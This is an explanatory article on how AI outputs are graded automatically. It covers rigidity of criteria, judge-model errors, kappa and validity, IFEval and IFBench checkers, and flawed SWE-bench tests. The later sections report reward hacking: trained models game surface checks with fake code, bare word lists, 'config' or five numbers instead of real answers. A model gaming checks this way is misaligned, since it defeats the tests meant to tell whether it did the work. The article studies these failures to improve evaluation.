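# Strict, semantic and vague criteria in the automated grading of AI outputs

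## What separates a surface-form check, a semantic criterion and a vague one?

Automated grading uses software to judge what an AI system has written. Companies and researchers rely on it because language models produce far more text than people can read. Benchmarks use the scores to compare models, while training runs feed them back to the model as a reward. Each requirement that a grader applies is a *criterion*, and a list of criteria for one task, often with weights, is a *rubric*. The grader, or *verifier*, can be an ordinary program or a second language model, called a *judge model*, which receives the output and the criterion and returns a verdict.

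A user might ask an AI, "Explain blockchain to my grandparents in at most 120 words, and mention banks." A program can count the words in the reply, but it can't tell whether the reply correctly explains that a blockchain is a shared record of transactions, with copies on many computers so that no single owner can quietly rewrite it. Even two careful readers might disagree about whether the reply is fun to read.

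*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,147 response pairs with human-written rubrics, defines a five-level scale for this difference. The scale, called constraint rigidity, measures how little room a criterion leaves for different acceptable outputs. The table paraphrases the levels and adds a criterion for the grandparents at each one.

| Rigidity | Meaning of the level | A criterion for the example |
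|---|---|---|
| 5 | An exact surface form, such as a format, a word count, a keyword or a set phrase, with no room for variation | "Has at most 120 words" |
| 4 | Particular content or structure, with slight freedom of wording | "States that a bank keeps its own record of payments, while many computers hold copies of a blockchain" |
| 3 | Meaning or logic that a grader can verify but that many different texts could satisfy | "Makes clear why nobody can secretly change an old entry" |
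| 2 | A general direction with nothing definite to check | "Suits readers without a technical background" |
| 1 | A subjective or abstract quality that graders cannot apply consistently | "Is engaging" |

Surface-form checks belong at level 5 because they test the form of a text and require no understanding of it. Semantic criteria sit around level 3, and vague ones at levels 1 and 2. Level 4 is borderline because the content is nearly fixed, but the grader still has to understand a sentence to find it. According to the scoring instructions in *RubricBench*, a 5 is not necessarily better than a 3.

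Different people can also turn the same request into criteria at different levels. "Mention banks" could become "contains the word 'banks'", which is a 5, or "refers to banks in some way", which is closer to a 3 and would accept a reply about "the branch where you keep your savings". The user probably never thought about the difference.

### Rigidity, necessity and the choice of grader

A criterion can be strict and still test for something nobody asked for, so Zhang and colleagues also score intent necessity on a separate scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the user explicitly requested what the criterion tests for or that every correct answer needs it. A 4 means that the user left the requirement unstated but good work on this task normally meets it. A 3 means that the criterion is helpful but optional, a 2 that it imposes something the user likely did not care about, and a 1 that it is irrelevant,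 invented or in conflict with the request.

The paper's example of an unstated requirement is avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents, which the request never mentions. That criterion is high on necessity and fairly low on rigidity. "Contains the word 'cryptography'" is as rigid as a criterion can be but low on necessity, since meeting it would make the explanation less useful to the grandparents. The judge model is instructed to ignore rigidity when scoring necessity, and necessity when scoring rigidity. Without this separation, the scales could not serve their purpose of comparing model-written with human-written criteria.

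A strict criterion also doesn't have to be checked by a program. Developers can give a word limit to a judge model, and many do. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, observed that GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. They tested two versions of a checking system on the same criteria and the same 820 labelled outputs. Both versions split each instruction into separate constraints and used GPT-4.1 throughout. In one, the model judged every constraint itself, and the system wrongly accepted 81 outputs and wrongly rejected 49. In the other, the model wrote short programs to check constraints such as length and keywords, and the system wrongly accepted 23 outputs and wrongly rejected 18.

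*LIFEBench* (2025) found that when models reported the length of their own text, the reported counts were closer to the requested length than the actual counts were. The models seem to anchor on the number in the instruction. A judge model given the criterion "at most 120 words" and a reply of 134 words could plausibly make the same mistake, though *LIFEBench* tested models as writers, not as judges.

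In other comparisons, judge models do better, or the result is less clear. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a judge model agreed with the programmatic checks on all 300 sampled cases. The same audit found programs making errors that no human reader would make. One checker split text at every full stop, including those inside a block of code, and counted eight sentences where the model had written five. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) compared a program and a judge model on constraints that contain a number, such as a budget cap. The program flagged 0.5% of the cases, and the judge marked 3.9% as not satisfied. The two graders therefore applied the constraints differently, but the gap doesn't show which of them was right.

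Some criteria need both code and a language model to grade them. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instruction following, sorts constraints into those that code can check alone, those that need only a language model, and those where a model must find a passage before code can test it. "The opening comparison takes at most 30 words" belongs to the third group, because code can easily count the words once a model has decided where the comparison ends.

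A program can also be used to check a criterion about meaning, usually by replacing it with a check on surface form. When Su and colleagues used the small model GPT-4o-mini in their system, it often misclassified constraints, and for a requirement about the topic of a text it wrote a program that looked for the topic's name. Such a program would reject a text about education that never uses the word "education" and accept a text about something else that does. The written criterion had a rigidity of about 3, but the program applied a check with a rigidity of 5.

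### Two questions in one scale

The rigidity scale has a flaw that affects any advice built on it, because it combines what a criterion is about, form or meaning, with how precisely it is stated. The top of the scale is defined by form, the middle by meaning, and the bottom by the absence of anything definite to check. The two properties often go together, but they don't have to. For example, "Keep it short" is about form but vague, while "Says that no single bank controls the record" is about meaning and quite precise.

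A vague criterion can be sharpened into either a semantic criterion or a surface-form check. Suppose the rubric contains "is easy to follow". Changing it to "gives an everyday comparison for each technical term" makes it more precise while still testing meaning. Changing it to "keeps every sentence under 15 words" also makes it more precise, and a program can check it, but it now tests form, so a reply made of short sentences about hash functions and consensus protocols would pass. Both rewrites raise the rigidity score, but only the first stays close to what the grandparents need.

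Researchers can score surface form and meaning separately. In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025), models explain scientific concepts under a 35-word limit. One measure records whether each explanation meets the limit, and a panel of three judge models separately rates whether it is correct. Separate scores show when a model does well on one measure and badly on the other, which an average could hide.

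### From verdicts to a score

Most rubrics do end in a single number. In the setup of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which is typical, a judge model reads a response and gives each criterion *k* a verdict *s*ₖ of 1 or 0. Each criterion has a weight *w*ₖ, and the score is the normalised weighted sum:

score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

If the word limit has a weight of 2, the mention of banks 1, the explanation of why nobody can secretly change an entry 4, and "is engaging" 1, a reply that fails only the explanation scores 4/8, or 0.5. In a holistic rating, the alternative, the judge gives one overall verdict on quality without a list of criteria.

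On a benchmark, the matter ends there. Reinforcement learning goes further:

In the common form of the method, the model in training writes several responses to the same prompt, and a verifier scores each one. The training algorithm then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Over many rounds, the model moves toward whatever the verifier rewards, whether or not the designer meant to reward it.

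A judge makes a *false acceptance* when it passes an output that does not meet the requirement, such as a 134-word reply when the limit is 120 words. It makes a *false rejection* when it fails an output that does meet the requirement. A single overall error rate can hide a strong lean toward one kind of error. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct verdicts were known by construction. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, and nearly all of these errors were false acceptances. It credited 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer who knew which five could rewrite them.

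### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same verdict. The obvious measure is the share of cases on which two graders agree, but two graders who guessed at random would agree on some cases too. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

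Suppose two judge models decide whether 100 replies are "engaging". Both accept 50, both reject 20, and they split on the other 30, with the first accepting 70 overall and the second 60. They agree on 70% of the replies, but two graders who accepted replies at the same rates without reading them would agree with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is removed from consideration. Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

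Kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, including one that treats each grader as tossing a fair coin, which makes *p*ₑ 0.5 and gives the two judges above a kappa of 0.40. Cohen's version can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare. If two graders check 100 replies against the word limit, pass 94 together, fail 2 together and each fail 2 that the other passed, they agree 96% of the time, but kappa is only 0.48 because almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to choosing judges by kappa partly for this reason. Its deeper objection is that kappa measures whether two graders are consistent with each other, and both can be wrong in the same way.

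Judge models tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine leading judge models together provide about as much independent information as two. A high kappa between such judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Reliability coefficients computed from a single judge can mislead even more. Zhu calculated a standard measure of internal consistency, which reflects how strongly the items on a checklist correlate with each other, and got 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied in quality. It mostly described the answers, so quoting it as the judge's reliability would have been wrong.

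*Validity* is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a thermometer welded to one reading, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't measure the weather. They split validity into two conditions that a tester can check by editing a text. The judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and it should change when an edit affects that quality enough to change the correct verdict. For the criterion "does not overstate what a blockchain can do", swapping the order of two clauses should not change the verdict, but replacing "hard to alter" with "impossible to alter" should.

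A judge that reliably keeps its verdict on harmless edits may still fail to change it on meaningful ones, and the reverse is also possible. The two kinds of edit are separate sets of cases, so any probability of keeping the verdict on the first can occur with any probability of changing it on the second. Chen and colleagues tested seven judge models on whether scientific claims overreach their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits changed the right answer. At settings where each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the meaningful ones.

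Validity also depends on what the reader takes a score to mean. A word counter validly measures length, but even a correct count is almost no evidence of whether the grandparents now understand blockchain.

### Quality, systematic error and noise

A simple equation brings these ideas together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who go on to plant known biases in judges to study the effects, write a judge's score as

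score = true quality + systematic error + noise.

Noise is the part of grading error that varies unpredictably from one grading to the next. It lowers reliability, but averaging nine independent gradings reduces its typical size to a third. Systematic error depends on some feature of the response, such as its length or a confident opening line. Averaging doesn't reduce it, because the same feature raises the score by the same amount every time.

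The equation is a simplified model. Wang and colleagues focus on a judge's biases, but a gap in the rubric also moves the score away from quality in a direction that a model can learn. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two problems. In the first, the verifier gives credit for a criterion that the response does not meet. In the second, every verdict is correct, but the rubric omits something important, such as factual precision or relevance. A better judge would correct the wrong verdicts but would not fill the gaps in the rubric.

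The term "true quality" also fits poorly when the criterion is vague. If one grandmother finds a reply charming and another finds it silly, neither has made an error, and there may be no single right value for the equation to contain. Counting all such disagreement as noise assumes there is one.

Optimisation exploits systematic error. *Gaming* means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for, and it is called *reward hacking* when a model learns it in training. According to Wang and colleagues, reward hacking occurs when the average systematic error in the model's responses rises during training while average true quality stalls or falls. Random error may reinforce a bad response once, but the model can't learn a way of writing that reproduces it.

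If a pass-or-fail grader makes random errors, accepting 10% of bad responses and rejecting 20% of good ones, a bad response scores 0.1 on average and a good one 0.8. The errors reduce the difference from 1 to 0.7, which slows learning, but the good response still scores higher on average. In general, the difference equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so learning should reverse only if that sum exceeds 1.

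Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the contrast in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the right answer, and deliberately corrupted the verifier. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false rejections did the same, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. Systematic false acceptances were far more damaging. Gupta and Joshi report that performance stalled at 64.3% correct when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. When the word was "python", performance fell to 0.6%. The models had begun to write imitation Python code followed by an invented output, which earned full reward and displaced the arithmetic.

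Noise can harm training, and not every systematic error is dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe one model that still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% without noise, after the rewards for 40% of the questions were randomly flipped, and another that collapsed at 30%. With a fixed training budget and a penalty for straying from the starting model, random errors can lower the final result, not just delay it. A systematic error matters only if the model can learn to exploit it. In one of the controlled experiments, the trigger word produced a false acceptance only half the time, and the model never exploited it. A judge that adds the same bonus to every response is also harmless, because training compares responses with one another. The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

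For the grandparents' request, the decomposition suggests a trade-off between noise and coverage. The word limit and keyword checks have almost no noise, since a program gives the same answer every time, but they miss nearly everything that makes the explanation good. A model could satisfy both with 100 words of nonsense about banks. "Is engaging" could in principle capture much more of what matters, but each grader has to supply a standard. This adds noise where those standards vary and systematic error where graders share a taste for, say, length or flattery. Semantic criteria would fall somewhere in between.

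This is a hypothesis, and it could be wrong in several ways. Programs might misread form often enough that strict checks lose their advantage in reliability. Judge models might give similar grades on vague criteria, though those grades could still be wrong. More precise wording might reduce noise only by narrowing what the criterion covers, or it might do one without the other. And strict checks' omission of quality might matter little in practice if models that learn to obey a word limit still explain blockchain as well as before.

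## How do programs check surface form, and when are they wrong?

A program always gives the same text the same verdict, but whether the verdict is right depends on decisions the programmer made, such as what counts as a word and whether a greeting is part of the answer. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, is a good example of these decisions because its code is short and public, and later benchmarks reuse much of its method.

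### Inside a checker

Zhou, Lu and colleagues built IFEval at Google because human graders were slow and expensive and judge models could be wrong (*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, 2023). They included only instructions that a simple program can verify, covering 25 types in nine groups. They left out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because nobody could state the standard clearly enough.

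| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word at least N times |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole reply in one language |
| Length | 4 | Write at least N words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly N bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
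| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues made the 541 prompts by attaching one to three of these instructions to a basic request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, then edited the prompts by hand. One prompt, in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, requests a summary of more than 300 words of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The file lists three checks for this prompt, covering the commas, the highlights and the length, but none for whether the text is a summary or is about Raymond.

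The length check counts the words and compares the count with a limit. IFEval's counter treats every unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores as a word. In a copy of the code on Hugging Face, the comparison allows only two relations, "less than" and "at least", so a programmer has to enter a limit of "at most 120 words" as "less than 121". If the programmer enters "less than 120" instead, the checker will always reject a reply of exactly 120 words.

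The keyword check searches the reply for the keyword, ignoring capitalization, and accepts a match inside a longer word. If the explanation of blockchain for grandparents must contain "banks", a reply that mentions "riverbanks" passes, but one that explains why "no bank can change the record" fails. The check for forbidden words matches only whole words. A reply that contains "riverbanks" but not "banks" as a separate word would therefore satisfy both "include the word 'banks'" and "do not include the word 'banks'".

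### What counts as a word?

A plain English sentence can have more than one correct word count. *Words and Tokens*, a textbook chapter on language processing, gives a sentence that has 16 words without punctuation and 18 with it. GNU's *What Constitutes a Word or Symbol?*, from the manual for the text editor Emacs, explains why its sample counter counts the hyphenated "multiply-by-seven" as three words. IFEval's counter does the same, and it also splits "can't" into "can" and "t".

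Chinese puts no spaces between words, so the same counter would treat everything between two punctuation marks as one word and might count a full paragraph as six or seven words. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark in Chinese and English, uses rules that account for the differences between the languages. It notes that most earlier benchmarks with program-checked instructions were centred on English.

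### Strict and loose scoring

Suppose a user wants blockchain explained in at most 15 words and asks for the word "Grandma" and the phrase "no single bank". The model puts "single" in bold, which in markdown, a simple notation for formatting, means placing two asterisks on each side:

```
For Grandma and Grandpa:
It's a shared record-book that no **single** bank can secretly rewrite.
```

Counting the words between spaces gives 15, which is within the limit. IFEval's counter gives 17 because it splits "It's" and "record-book" in two. The search for "no single bank" also fails because asterisks interrupt the phrase, although the grandparents would see exactly those words on the screen.

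Zhou and colleagues knew about this kind of false rejection. Their own example is an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake", where the model puts the sentence in bold. They therefore compute two verdicts. The *strict* verdict comes from the reply as written. For the *loose* verdict, the program also tries the reply without its first line, without its last line and without both, and then repeats all four versions with the asterisks removed. That makes eight versions, and

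loose(reply, instruction) = 1 if strict(version *t*, instruction) = 1 for at least one *t* from 1 to 8.

The idea behind removing lines is to ignore openings such as "Sure, here it is:" and closings such as "Hope it helps." For the reply above, the verdicts are:

| Requirement | Strict | Loose | A version that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15 words | Fail (17) | Pass | First line removed (13) |
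| Contains "Grandma" | Pass | Pass | The reply as written |
| Contains "no single bank" | Fail | Pass | Asterisks removed |

Loose scoring corrects the mistake about the bold type. Its result on length is harder to defend, because it leaves out a line that the grandparents will read. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that removing a line can let an overlong reply pass, and they use the loose score only to complement the strict one.

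The scoring script by Google Research (2024) has a further weakness. It tests each instruction separately against the eight versions, so different instructions can pass on different versions. In the example, the reply passes all three requirements even though no single version meets them all. Every version short enough for the limit lacks either "Grandma" or the phrase about the bank.

### Four scores from one set of replies

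IFEval also combines the verdicts in two ways. *Instruction-level accuracy* is the share of all instructions that the model followed. *Prompt-level accuracy* is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. Under strict scoring, the reply to the grandparents scores one third at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level. Prompt-level accuracy falls quickly as the number of instructions per prompt grows. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, it follows every instruction in only 73% of prompts that contain three.

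Combined with strict and loose scoring, this produces four results. For GPT-4 in November 2023 they were:

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Per prompt | 76.89% | 79.30% |
| Per instruction | 83.57% | 85.37% |

Papers do not all report the same IFEval score. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) gives the two strict scores, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, which for GPT-4 would come to 81.3%. Depending on the measure, the score for the same GPT-4 replies could be anywhere from 77% to 85%, a range that can easily be wider than a gap of a few points between models. A reader who compares two papers therefore needs to know which measure each one used.

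### New constraints for models that knew the old ones

By 2025, IFEval no longer separated models well, because many scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Its 25 instruction types were public, and developers trained models on them. The technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes combining synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list to produce training data. A high score could therefore mean that a model follows precise instructions in general, or only that it follows the 25 types it was trained on.

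Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to tell the two apart. They wrote 58 new constraints, some based on what users had tried with models, and kept only those that a Python function could easily check. They attached these to real user requests held back from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. The benchmark has 300 prompts. One, reproduced in the documentation of the testing tool EvalScope, is a long question about what the world's smartest man should do when surrounded by corruption. The answer must contain "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice, "whisper" three times, "labyrinth" five times and "paradox" seven times.

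Scores were much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, scored below 50% on IFBench, as did the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. An 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench. It followed 94% of IFEval's "detectable" instructions, such as those for titles and bullet points, but only 35% of IFBench's format constraints and 7% of its word-choice constraints.

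Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its particular constraints better than the general skill. The drop alone does not prove this, because the new constraints are also harder. One requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. These would probably be difficult even for a model that had never seen IFEval.

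A separate experiment gives better evidence because it kept the types of instruction the same and changed only the numbers. For example, a model trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on such non-overlapping ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range, so part of what the models learned was specific to the numbers they were trained on.

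IFBench's new constraints are also harder to check. IFEval's programs mostly count and match characters, but IFBench includes "The response must start with a verb" and a constraint that words must alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables. To check these, a program has to classify "Record" as a noun or a verb, or count the syllables in "every". Its result will be repeatable, but a careful reader might disagree with it.

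IFBench has since become a standard measure, and the scores below 50% do not show how current models perform. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found large differences in constraint satisfaction. They used the loose prompt-level score, so their results are not directly comparable with strict scores. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis and several developers measure instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone, even though a nearly empty answer can earn full marks.

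### Where the rules run out

Few people need a reply that uses only words whose lengths are prime numbers, and Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of their constraints seem contrived. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank Capital One, starts from instructions that a business might give. In its benchmark, MOSAIC, models write marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos. Each of the 4,000 prompts sets up to 20 constraints, drawn from a list of 21.

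Programs check 12 of the 21. They count paragraphs and the sentences in each, look for required and forbidden keywords, test whether lines begin with a dash, and try to read the reply as JSON, a data format. To check "vary sentence length", the program calculates the standard deviation of sentence lengths.

GPT-4o-mini judges the other nine constraints. Eight of them cover whether the text keeps to one tone, puts the most important information first, avoids contradictions, supports its claims, has a clear purpose, uses unambiguous language, describes the product correctly and backs up any superlatives. The ninth, "use positive language", is a borderline case. MOSAIC lists it among the lexical constraints, next to the keyword checks, and it names words to prefer, such as "benefit", and words to avoid, such as "problem". A program could search for those words, but it would wrongly reject "You'll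 never have a problem with the battery again".

On 250 replies, the judge's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts. Moving a constraint from a program to a judge therefore introduces a different kind of disagreement.

The programs in MOSAIC are less strict than the constraints they check. Most return a fraction between 0 and 1, and the benchmark counts a constraint as followed if the fraction is at least 0.5. For "individual sentences should not exceed 25 words", the fraction is the share of sentences within the limit, so an email would pass even if half its sentences were 40 words long. All seven models scored above 99.5% on this constraint, but they could have done so with many sentences over the limit. A reply can also leave out half of the required keywords and still pass.

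MOSAIC also has a readability constraint, which resembles what the grandparents need. The text should score between 70 and 80 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

This was hard for models, whose success rates ranged from 42% to 81%. The formula uses only the lengths of sentences and words, so shuffling the words within each sentence makes the text unreadable but doesn't change the score.

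### Correct answers in the wrong form

Errors over hyphens and asterisks affect borderline replies. False rejections are more serious when the requirement is about meaning but the program accepts only some forms of a correct answer.

Mathematics seems well suited to grading by programs because most test questions have one right answer. A typical rule-based checker finds the final answer in the response, removes spaces and other incidental marks, and compares the remainder with a stored solution. Some checkers also use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. Every step can fail on a correct answer. For example, the program needs a rule for accepting "150 minutes" when the stored solution is "2.5 hours", and a rule for whether order matters when the solution is a pair of numbers.

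Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, found that rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, though nearly every answer they accepted was correct. At that rate, a model that solves 80% of the problems would score about 69%. The rejection rate rose as the models being graded became stronger. Model-based verifiers recognised more of the equivalent answers but were easier to fool during training.

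Tests in programming benchmarks can also reject correct answers, even though they run the code instead of comparing its text. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a problem description and edits the code, and the benchmark then runs two sets of tests. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains, one set should fail before the edit and pass after it, which shows that the problem is solved. The other should pass before and after, which shows that the edit broke nothing else. OpenAI created this version because tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions.

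The repair left flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working code. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5% of the 138 audited problems had tests that relied on details the description never mentioned, such as function names, and 18.8% had tests that checked for unrelated features.

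A programmer asked to "add a function that counts the words in a document" might name it `word_count`. If the test looks for `count_words`, the code fails even if it counts correctly. The request specified only what the function should do, but the test also requires a particular name, much as a keyword check for "mention banks" requires a particular word.

The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it covered, which OpenAI had selected because models struggled with them. The Decoder overstated the result by applying that percentage to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number 82, or 16% of the benchmark, and 362 problems were not audited. These flaws still change how the scores should be read. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tests, rather than the models, could explain much of the remaining gap.

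Overly specific tests may also favour models that have seen the answers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's tests showed that leading models from three companies, including its own GPT-5.2, had memorised some of the original fixes. A model that has memorised the fix will use the function name the test requires, while one that solves the problem independently has to guess it.

### Code that passes and still isn't good enough

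Tests can also accept code that the people responsible for the software would reject. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but reviewers who examined the code as a whole found that none of it could be added to the project without changes. Code that did its main job often lacked adequate tests or documentation of its own, or fell short of the project's standards for formatting and quality.

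The study covered 18 tasks and one model from early 2025, so it could show that the gap exists but not how large it usually is. In a follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review code that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified itself. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests.

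Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and they rejected some human-written changes that their projects had accepted, so METR adjusted its estimate. The comparison still somewhat disadvantages the agents, which could not revise their work after comments as human contributors normally would. The finding is therefore better evidence of what passing a test means than of what the agents could have achieved.

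The tests would almost always pass the same code again, whereas a maintainer might change their mind about it a week later. Despite this consistency, the tests had passed a lot of code that the projects would not have used.

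## Can a model pass surface-form checks without answering the request?

Researchers saw scores rise while writing got worse well before chatbots were common. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), a model learned to summarise news articles with a reward from ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. This training raised one form of the ROUGE score from 38.30 to 41.16, but human ratings of readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. One summary of a Formula 1 report broke down into the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but scored higher on ROUGE than the earlier version. Combining the ROUGE reward with ordinary training on human-written summaries raised readability to 7.04 and kept about half of the gain in ROUGE.

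*Tulu 3* (2024) described a similar failure with IFEval's constraints. The model earned 10 points if its reply passed the checks and 0 if it didn't, minus a penalty of β × KL. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for its replies have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.01, the model produced replies with no meaningful content. Most of the sample replies made sense with β at 0.1, but when a prompt asked for the length of a pen and required five paragraphs, the model wrote only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5".

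Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on a wider range of constraints and found the same behaviour. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model wrote little except those five words, repeated in bold. The reply contained the required words, but no check tested whether it solved the problem.

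### Full marks for five numbers

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues tested whether leading models do this too. They scored each reply to an IFBench prompt on constraint satisfaction, which IFBench's programs measure, and on response quality. For response quality, three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well the reply answered the request from 1 to 10, and their ratings were averaged. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality.

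Yoon and colleagues also gave models the requests without any constraints, to check whether the models that followed the most constraints were simply worse at answering questions. All the models in this comparison answered the unconstrained requests well. Adding the constraints lowered the quality of their answers, and it fell furthest for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

One of DeepSeek V4 Pro's replies is an extreme case. Given only the request, the model wrote a substantive explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the entire reply was:

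```
No. 0 1 2 3 4,
```

The judges rated it 2.00, but IFBench counts it as a complete success.

Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of models from OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but answered requests less well. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so this comparison can't show that the constraint rewards caused the decline.

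### Training on the checks alone

A controlled experiment by Yoon and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained three small models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. They trained each Qwen model both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, for a total of five configurations. The training set had 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints that a reply met.

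On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in every configuration. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only quality rater for this benchmark.

The effect was strongest for constraints on individual words, such as a limit on how often any word may appear. The models failed these constraints most often before training. Training produced the largest gains in compliance here, but also the largest losses in quality, and the replies became much shorter. A short reply can follow such rules more easily because it contains fewer words that could break them.

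One prompt asked what a piece of Python code does and allowed no word to appear more than five times. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B explained the code in three sentences, met the constraint and received a 7 for quality. After training, the model replied only "config", which also met the constraint but received a 1 for quality.

Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where the starting model had failed the checks and the trained model passed. Some of that loss might be unavoidable, because a difficult constraint can rule out the best answers. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where both models passed. On those prompts, as in the Python example, the starting model had already given a better reply that met the constraints.

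The explanation is the better reply, but it earns the same score as "config" whenever both pass. A longer reply has more chances to break a rule, so the shorter "config" probably passes more often over many attempts, and training therefore favours it.

### The missing term

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the reward omits. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a reply. The probability that an ideal assistant gives reply *y* to the full prompt is

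p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = p(*c* | *y*, *x*) × p(*y* | *x*) / p(*c* | *x*).

The denominator doesn't depend on the reply, so the most probable reply is the one that maximises

log p(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log p(*y* | *x*).

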